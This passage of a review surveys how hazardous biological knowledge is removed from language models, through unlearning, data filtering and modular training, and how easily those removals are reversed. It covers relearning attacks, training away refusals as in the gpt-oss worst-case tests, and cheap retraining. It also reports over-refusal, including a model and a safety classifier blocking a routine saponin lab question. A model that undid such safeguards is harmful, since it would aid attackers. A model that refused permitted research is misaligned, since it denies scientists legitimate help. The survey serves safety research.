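Four methods in the table look selective by their test scores but unselective by their internal changes. Across all 12 methods, the two measures of selectivity are essentially uncorrelated (*r* = −0.13). In the extreme case, DPO changed the model's sensitivities by 17.82% on adjacent text and 7.60% on hazardous text, yet reduced adjacent accuracy by only 6.6%.

Ataee and Triantafillou leave two explanations open: the internal changes may have no practical consequence, or the multiple-choice questions may fail to detect the damage. Their perplexity figures seem to support the second explanation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. DPO left it unchanged on Wikipedia articles, but on adjacent text DPO multiplied it by about 10²⁸, compared with about 10² for RMU. After DPO, the model still picked the right letter almost as often as before, but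 it could apparently no longer predict ordinary scientific prose in any useful sense, so a biologist who wanted an explanation would have lost much more than 6.6%.

The internal measure tracks sensitivity, so a change in it doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. Ataee and Triantafillou say it could reflect removal, suppression or a new way of expressing the same facts. Their relearning experiment points to suppression. They trained each model briefly on 50 documents from the forget set, and the RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the two hazardous fields. Its biology score rose from 32.9% to 69.4%, almost exactly its original level. Accuracy on the adjacent questions also fully recovered, so RMU had mostly hidden the legitimate knowledge too.

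Adaptive-RMU regained 0.30. Gradient ascent regained nothing and gradient difference only 0.0015, because those models were scoring close to chance on everything and a little training on 50 documents couldn't repair them. A ranking based only on resistance to relearning would have put these badly damaged models first.

These results strengthen the usual dual-use argument for open-weight models. An attacker can recover the hazardous knowledge with a little training, while ordinary users who run the model as downloaded lose the adjacent knowledge. Removal can therefore harm legitimate users more than it hinders a determined attacker, though a well-staffed laboratory could also retrain the model.

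The damage also depends on the model. On Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced hazardous accuracy by 52% and adjacent accuracy by 36%, and the adjacency gap was negative. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model, RMU and most of the other methods had almost no effect on any score, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much damage successful unlearning would do at that size. The damage also depends on whether the model learned the material in pretraining or fine-tuning. When Ataee and Triantafillou used NPO to make models forget passages from novels learned in fine-tuning, the internal change was 13.29% on the target text and 0.03% on other passages from the same fictional world. For hazardous biology, which models learn in pretraining, NPO changed the neighbouring knowledge twice as much as the target.

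### Keeping the concept and losing the harmful use

TRIAGE treats knowledge as part of either the hazard or its surroundings. Much dual-use knowledge doesn't divide that way, because the same concept, such as encryption, has both harmful and harmless uses. Kale and Harris's benchmark, ConceptGuard, addresses this case by pairing harmful and harmless uses. Its score, contextual separation, is helpfulness minus harmfulness.

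Besides the four unlearning methods, Kale and Harris trained two models for comparison. One learned only the harmless half of the data. The other learned the harmless half plus short refusals to all the harmful requests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught both halves, no unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
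| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Refusal training | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Taught only the harmless half | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed harmfulness mainly by making the model useless. RMU preserved more helpfulness but left four times as much harmfulness as refusal training did. Refusal training separated the two better, though it lost slightly more helpfulness than RMU, which Kale and Harris attribute partly to over-refusal. The model that never saw the harmful half of the data was both the most helpful and the least harmful, so not every model has to trade helpfulness for harmlessness on this data.

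Refusal training had an advantage here because the test requests closely resembled the ones the model had been trained to refuse, and nobody tried to jailbreak it. The benchmark also leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so it covers fraud and disinformation better than catastrophic weapons. Because GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 the harmless ones, a model might tell them apart partly by style. RMU's separation rose from 0.26 to 0.53 as the Qwen models grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters, which is more encouraging for unlearning.

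ConceptGuard requires a model to keep its knowledge and learn when to withhold it, which is rather different from forgetting. For example, the model should still understand encryption but refuse to help an extortionist use it. For concepts like this, ideal unlearning would look a lot like very good refusal.

### When a safe answer reflects ignorance

A model that gives no harmful help with a scientific request may be refusing, or may not know enough to help. If most safe answers came from ignorance, safe models would tend to be poor scientific assistants. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish refusal from ignorance with *SoSBENCH*, a benchmark of 3,000 hazardous requests in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They built the requests around substances and concepts that official regulations class as dangerous, and often replaced a familiar name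 with a technical one that takes expertise to recognise.

In a pilot study of five models, Jiang and colleagues asked each model whether it had the knowledge to answer harmless questions about the scientific terms in the requests. When a model had replied safely to the original request, they attributed the reply to safety training if the model said it had the knowledge, and to ignorance if it said it didn't. They attributed most of the safe replies to safety training.

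The method is crude because models can be wrong about what they know, and knowing what a compound is doesn't mean knowing how to misuse it. The selection of requests also biases the result. Jiang and colleagues kept only requests for which at least one of three small models had produced a harmful answer, which removed many questions that a model would be unable to answer for lack of knowledge. Still, the result agrees with Epifantsev and colleagues' finding that models usually know the answers to multiple-choice questions that they would refuse to answer if asked in open-ended form.

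Jiang and colleagues also tested models that had undergone RMU. Mixtral gave policy-violating replies to 79.2% of the biology requests before unlearning and 57.2% after, but its average over all six subjects fell only from 80.6% to 77.5%. For Zephyr, the biology rate fell from 93.0% to 87.0%. These rates are high for models that score near random on WMDP, but the grader counted any direct attempt to comply as a violation, even if the content was only partly correct. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether a model tries to comply, and an RMU model may still do so with much less knowledge to draw on.

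### Over-refusal in biology

If a model still has the knowledge it refuses to share, legitimate users lose access to it only when the model or its filters refuse wrongly, though that can still be a serious loss. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, describes a test from September 2026. Quick, a molecular biologist, wanted a research summary on saponin, a soap-like substance that laboratories use to break open human cells in clinical samples so that the microbes are easier to study. The question was how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the technique works best in a high concentration of salt.

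Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, answered, as did the open-weight models Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Quick graded the answers between 60% and 85%, with Opus 5 at 75%. Kimi and DeepSeek gave the best answers, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents.

This test was a single question graded by the person who wrote it, so it can't establish how often any model refuses. But it shows that a leading model declined routine laboratory work that other models handled well. Constantinides and Quick report that an earlier Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of genetic sequence) in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Researchers can't plan their work around a tool this inconsistent, because it may stop halfway through a task.

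Refusal training may have had little to do with the interruption. According to the message that Opus 5.5 displays in such cases, safeguards interrupted the session after flagging it, and these safeguards are stronger because the model is more capable. Constantinides and Quick blame an overly sensitive classifier. The company can loosen a classifier that is separate from the model, for everyone or for selected customers, without retraining the model.

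A low average rate of false refusals can hide a much higher rate for one profession. Wybitul cites a false refusal rate of around 0.5% for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of commercial filters, and estimates that 0.85% of queries to a general assistant concern pathogens. In the extreme case where all the false refusals fell on those queries, the filters would block nearly 60% of them while still letting 99.5% of all queries through.

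Both the classifier and the trained refusal work only from a request's text, so they can distinguish dangerous people from legitimate ones only when the two write differently. That is often the case with crude requests, but a competent attacker and a competent virologist would phrase some questions the same way. Relying on the text also gives an attacker a reason to invent a respectable purpose.

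### Limited help instead of refusal

In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed *safe completions* as an alternative to outright refusal. Their training method grades the model's answers instead of classifying requests as acceptable or unacceptable. When full help would be dangerous, the model can offer as much as is safe, such as a general explanation without working instructions.

Jiang and colleagues allow for this in their grading. A reply to one of their hazardous requests counts as safe if it refuses, even if it adds high-level guidance or safer alternatives, as long as it has no operational content. They also used GPT-4.1 to sort the requests by type. About 61% were for a procedure or a piece of writing that would serve some misuse, and only 0.2% were for a plain fact. This fits the idea that much of the danger lies in turning knowledge into instructions, though it partly reflects how they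 built the benchmark.

Safe completions assume that some level of detail is useful to honest people and useless to dangerous ones, rather than requiring the model to guess who the user is or what the user wants. That assumption is plausible for a student who wants to understand how a class of toxins works, but much less so for a working scientist, who often needs the details. If a model treated the saponin question as sensitive, it might explain the mechanism and leave out the concentrations. Quick noted that only one of the answers gave the final concentration in the digestion buffer as the relevant condition.

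A patient attacker could also collect many limited answers and combine them. Each might be safe by itself, so a model that judges one answer at a time might not detect the combined risk. Like refusals, safe completions offer little protection against someone who can edit the model.

### Access by verified identity

Wybitul argues that whether a question is harmful can depend on facts that aren't in the text, so analyzing the text more carefully won't solve the problem. Wybitul proposes that the company check who is asking. Experts would sort sensitive content into categories, each with its own kind of verification. In Wybitul's example, anyone can get basic biology, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and detailed questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Commercial identity checks cost less than $2 per user.

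The case for verifying users is strongest where a model would otherwise refuse. The company can ask for verification only then, so legitimate users are no worse off and gain a way to get past a refusal. Safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all attackers.

Extending the checks to questions that models currently answer is harder to justify. It would obstruct attackers who split a harmful plan into innocent-looking pieces, but it would also create a new barrier for honest users. Wybitul considers a deliberately bad version in which every question about pathogens needs verification, and estimates that it would affect only the 0.85% of queries already mentioned. Those could include most of the questions a virologist asks at work, though the virologist would only need to verify once.

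The scheme assumes that credentials are a good guide to intentions. A certificate shows that its holder has had some training and has something to lose, but it can't rule out a malicious insider or a stolen account. Wybitul also acknowledges that linking people's names to their questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that researchers in countries without the right certificates could be locked out.

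Companies have begun to use a version of this idea. In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), the company limited access to organizations that work to improve human health, carry out legitimate research and maintain strong security and governance controls. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) describes a programme from May that sponsors access for vetted outside developers who work on pandemic preparedness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announces that the model left preview on September 11 and is now available to eligible organizations worldwide.

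OpenAI has a separate tier for its mainline models. Applicants must describe their organization and planned work, according to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services and admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. It weighs biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access.

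These programmes vet organizations, whereas Wybitul's proposal would verify individual users. They assume that an institution can vouch for its members and will notice if one misuses the model. Vetting organizations is probably a better safeguard than scanning a user's passport, since laboratories already supervise staff who handle dangerous materials. But it excludes people who have no suitable institution, such as an independent researcher or a student at a college that never applied.

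GPT-Rosalind also weakens the premise that a developer must give every user the same knowledge. Wybitul thought dozens of specialised models would be too many to maintain, but a company can evidently manage one for a valuable field. It could therefore remove expert virology from its public model and keep it in a separate model for approved laboratories, if it had a removal method that worked. This is possible only while the company controls access to both models. The open-weight models in the saponin test answered without an identity check, and their developers can't add one to copies people have already downloaded.

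## Models that never learned the knowledge

Researchers usually judge unlearning against an *oracle*, a model trained from scratch without the hazardous text. An oracle has no hidden facts that a jailbreak or a little further training could bring out, so it can also serve as a standard for refusal training.

Training a model to match an oracle's outputs can succeed almost perfectly and still leave a capability in the model's parameters that the oracle lacks. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and an oracle of the same design on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages until the two models' predictions were nearly identical. When they later trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model regained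 the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which started from random parameters and learned only by copying the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

### How developers filter the training text

Pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for experts to read, so a developer can only approximate an oracle. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) used a quick automatic check followed by a more careful one. A language model listed suspicious terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the collection, went straight into the training text. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then screened the rest. Running it took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

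A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier has a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. In a collection with 1,000 hazardous documents, this filter would catch 980 and miss 20. It would also discard about 1,250 harmless documents, probably many of them from neighbouring fields. A stricter threshold would catch some of the 20 missed documents but discard more legitimate science.

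Filters can also miss hazardous material when it makes up only a few lines of an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that quoted French phrases. They also point out that some of the text that improves a model's ability in a subject may not mention the subject, so a classifier that looks for text about the subject would miss it.

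In practice, filtering pretraining data can have a modest effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). On a test of harmful capabilities, this lowered the model's score above random guessing by about a third, with no loss of beneficial capabilities.

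### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed about 8% of the main collection and 9% of the higher-quality text used at the end of training. A weaker version applied the classifier to that final text and removed 5% of it.

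Neither filter noticeably lowered the models' scores on general tests outside biology. On a fill-in version of the WMDP biology questions, the filtered models scored at chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models with circuit breakers, so filtering was the less effective safeguard by that measure. The researchers had trained even the unfiltered model only far enough to score 50% on the standard WMDP biology test.

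Filtering did much better once the researchers tried to undo each safeguard. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the hazardous subjects, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also quickly disabled the circuit breakers but didn't change the filtered models' hazard scores, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to restore.

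Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. Earlier studies by other researchers found that models that had seen less harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. If they are right, filtering can keep a model from gaining a capability, but the model still needs training in how to behave.

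### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Ordinary pretraining adds up the loss from every token in a text. Their method multiplies each token's loss by a mask *m*:

loss = −Σₜ *m*ₜ · log p(token *t* | earlier tokens)

The mask is 0 for tokens that a classifier flags and 1 for the rest. In the sentence "The climbers waited while a medic splinted the fractured tibia", the classifier might flag the last four words, so the model would learn only from the first six. The model still reads the flagged words as context. A stricter version, called token removal, also replaces them with a placeholder.

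Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which are too weak for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead while keeping biology. Token filtering preserved more biology than document filtering for the same loss of medicine. An unfiltered model could match the largest model trained with token removal at predicting medical text using less than 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The models trained with token removal scored around chance on two medical exams and lost a little biology knowledge.

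The effect grew with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model improves on virology papers mostly by getting better at English, which it can learn from any text. A large model, on their account, has already learned most of that, so more of its further improvement depends on virology itself. However, the trend is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. In a summary of the work, Roland and colleagues caution that bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Absolute ability is what matters to a developer worried about what a model can do for an attacker.

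A model can evidently learn to refuse questions about a subject it never studied. Rathi and Radford also gave identical refusal training to filtered and unfiltered models. The models with token removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusal is easy to learn here because the model only has to tell unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to set different rules for different parts of a missing subject.

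### Suppressing the knowledge during pretraining

Even with a good filter, a model may infer some of the removed knowledge from the remaining text. *DETER* filters medical documents out of the training text and also trains the model against them. After every 50 steps of normal pretraining, it takes one step of gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Gradient ascent often severely damages a finished model, but here normal training resumes after each step and can presumably repair most of the unintended damage.

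The table gives results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The first column of numbers shows how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The other columns show how much each model's loss rose on general text and on biology questions, so lower is better there.

| Method | Tokens to regain medical knowledge | Change in general loss | Change in loss on biology questions |
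|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Regaining the knowledge took about 20 times as much retraining with DETER as with document filtering alone, and DETER did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than token filtering or RMU. In the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters, the advantage was only threefold. But on medical test questions, the gap between DETER and token filtering had closed by the end of a longer round of retraining. And 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

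The absolute numbers vary enormously between studies. Document filtering withstood 0.10 million tokens of further training in one study and up to 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies removed different subjects from models of different sizes, and they measured recovery differently. Models regain the ability to predict medical prose more easily than the ability to answer hard questions. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, but they don't agree either. Rathi and Radford found that, in their largest model, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing token removal took 13 times as many. The evidence consistently shows that filtering is harder to undo than unlearning, but how much harder is very uncertain.

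### A test on protein models

The same questions arise for models trained on biological sequences instead of prose. A protein language model learns to fill in missing parts of a protein's amino acid chain, and biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect the protein. Developers usually release these models with open weights. Some developers already filter the training data. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

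Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well this works in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in non-viral proteins, but on average only 36% as much in viral ones. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost no decline.

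Further training on the missing sequences restored the performance lost to filtering at every model size, and cost at most about $80 in computing time even for the largest model. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens of further training, which is impressive compared with earlier safeguards, but processing that many tokens is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could reverse this filtering for less than $100.

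O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone able to run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands, but argue that good training data will be the main obstacle. Even WMDP, a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous data, was expensive to make. This argument is reasonable for expertise that few people have written down. It is much weaker for protein sequences, which biologists collect in public databases, and for any field whose papers are easy to download. Filtering an open-weight model's training data therefore probably stops people who lack the skill or data to retrain the model, but only delays those who have both.

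### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A company that wanted to offer approved laboratories a fuller version of a filtered model would have to train a second model, which is extremely expensive at the largest sizes. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, can produce both versions from one training run.

Shilov and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, developed an improved version. They reserve a small set of parameters in every layer for the hazardous subject. When the model trains on text labelled hazardous, only the reserved parameters change. For some of the text labelled harmless, the developer switches off the reserved parameters so that the others learn to work without them. Training on the rest of the text, including anything the labels missed, can change every parameter. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero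 to get the restricted model and keeps an untouched copy as the full model.

This method works well despite labelling errors. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled hazardous text also changes mostly those parameters. In a test on English and Spanish stories, the researchers aimed to remove Spanish but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. An ordinary model trained on data filtered with the same labels would have seen all 144 million.

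A second test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain that knowledge, compared with 85 to 92 million after data filtering and 13 million after the unlearning method RMU. The method used about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module per subject to the MLP block in each layer, and the layer's output is

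*h*_out = *E*_core(*h*_in) + Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*_in)

where *E*_core is the main block, *E*ᵢ is the module for subject *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models. In tests with 800 million parameters, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering out its subject, and resisted retraining about as well. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering. It predicted text in the missing subjects as well as a normal model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Even 60% is far from complete ignorance, although some of it reflects a general command of English that helps with any text.

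GRAM comes close to the modular design that Wybitul proposed for verified users. So far, Roland and colleagues have measured it only by how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether later training to follow instructions or refuse requests would weaken the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and may never.

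### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Gradient routing has to start at the beginning of pretraining. For a model that already exists, Lee and colleagues propose *distillation*, in which a new model learns to reproduce the existing model's next-token probabilities. Their bilingual experiment suggested that distillation does not transfer hidden knowledge to the new model. They therefore first applied standard unlearning methods, including RMU, to the existing model, and then trained a randomly initialised model on the unlearned model's outputs.

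The fresh models relearned the missing skills much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as an oracle. This makes sense if the unlearned model's knowledge doesn't show in its predictions, because the new model then can't copy it. By the same reasoning, any hazardous knowledge that does show may pass to the new model. The results were weaker in arithmetic after RMU, which had left more of the unwanted skill in place and done more damage to other skills.

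Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged parameters = (1 − α) · unlearned parameters + αβ · random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting it to 1 replaces it entirely with noise, whose strength is set by β. Values in between save computation but make the unlearning easier to undo. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. Developers already distil large models into smaller ones that take less computation to run, so some could add unlearning before that step with little extra computation. They could then keep the original model for approved users.

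### Web search, inference and scale

A model whose training data was filtered to remove information about a hazard can still use that information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did poorly without the abstract but did well, like the unfiltered model, when the prompt included it. A filtered model with a search engine may therefore have much of the capability that the filter was meant to prevent.

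Search may quickly supply a published fact that a filtered model lacks, but it helps little with knowledge that only a few experts have and nobody has written down. Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models stopped them from answering well even when they were given the abstract, so filtering and circuit breakers complement each other. No defense the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with a supplied abstract, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use both.

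A capable model might also work out missing facts from the science it kept, as Barez and colleagues argue. The experiments so far can't settle this, because their largest language models had 6.9 billion parameters and most tests measured recall of facts or prediction of text, not long chains of reasoning. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the benefits of filtering could shrink again in much larger models, which may learn a lot from the few documents that slip through the filter or from a few examples in a prompt. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about the hazard, which would give monitoring software more to detect, but this helps only when a company hosts the model.

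Filtering training data adds little to the cost of training a model. It can't repair a finished model, but developers regularly train new ones. The more serious drawback is that filtering removes some legitimate knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge. In *DETER*, even plain document filtering made the model worse at biology, although the researchers had tried to remove only medicine.

### Measuring capability before a release

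Given these uncertainties, a developer who wants to release a model's weights can't judge how dangerous the model is from its safeguards. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight reasoning model. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will change.

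They therefore trained the model as an attacker might, first reducing its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping its general capabilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Refusal was the wrong thing to measure, as the results on one set of questions about biological threats show. The release candidate scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it did better than human experts. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

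OpenAI compared the results with its own threshold for High capability and with models that anyone could already download. In biology, High capability means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. On most of OpenAI's tests, the strengthened model did worse than o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had judged to be below the threshold. On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched the score gpt-oss got before the extra training. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the strengthened model did not reach High capability in either field, and Wallace and colleagues report that their findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

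OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining text and also roughly halved several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and the full amount of biology text. Once both models had stopped refusing, they did about equally well on biology tests. This suggests that a model can learn much the same biology from half as many documents, though it doesn't test the removal of all hazardous text.

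METR (2025) reviewed the method for OpenAI but did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Measured capability is a better basis for that decision than refusal rates, because it concerns what an attacker could end up with. But the measurement depends on how well the testers bring the capability out. If someone later finds a better way to train or equip the model, the developer can't take back the released copies.
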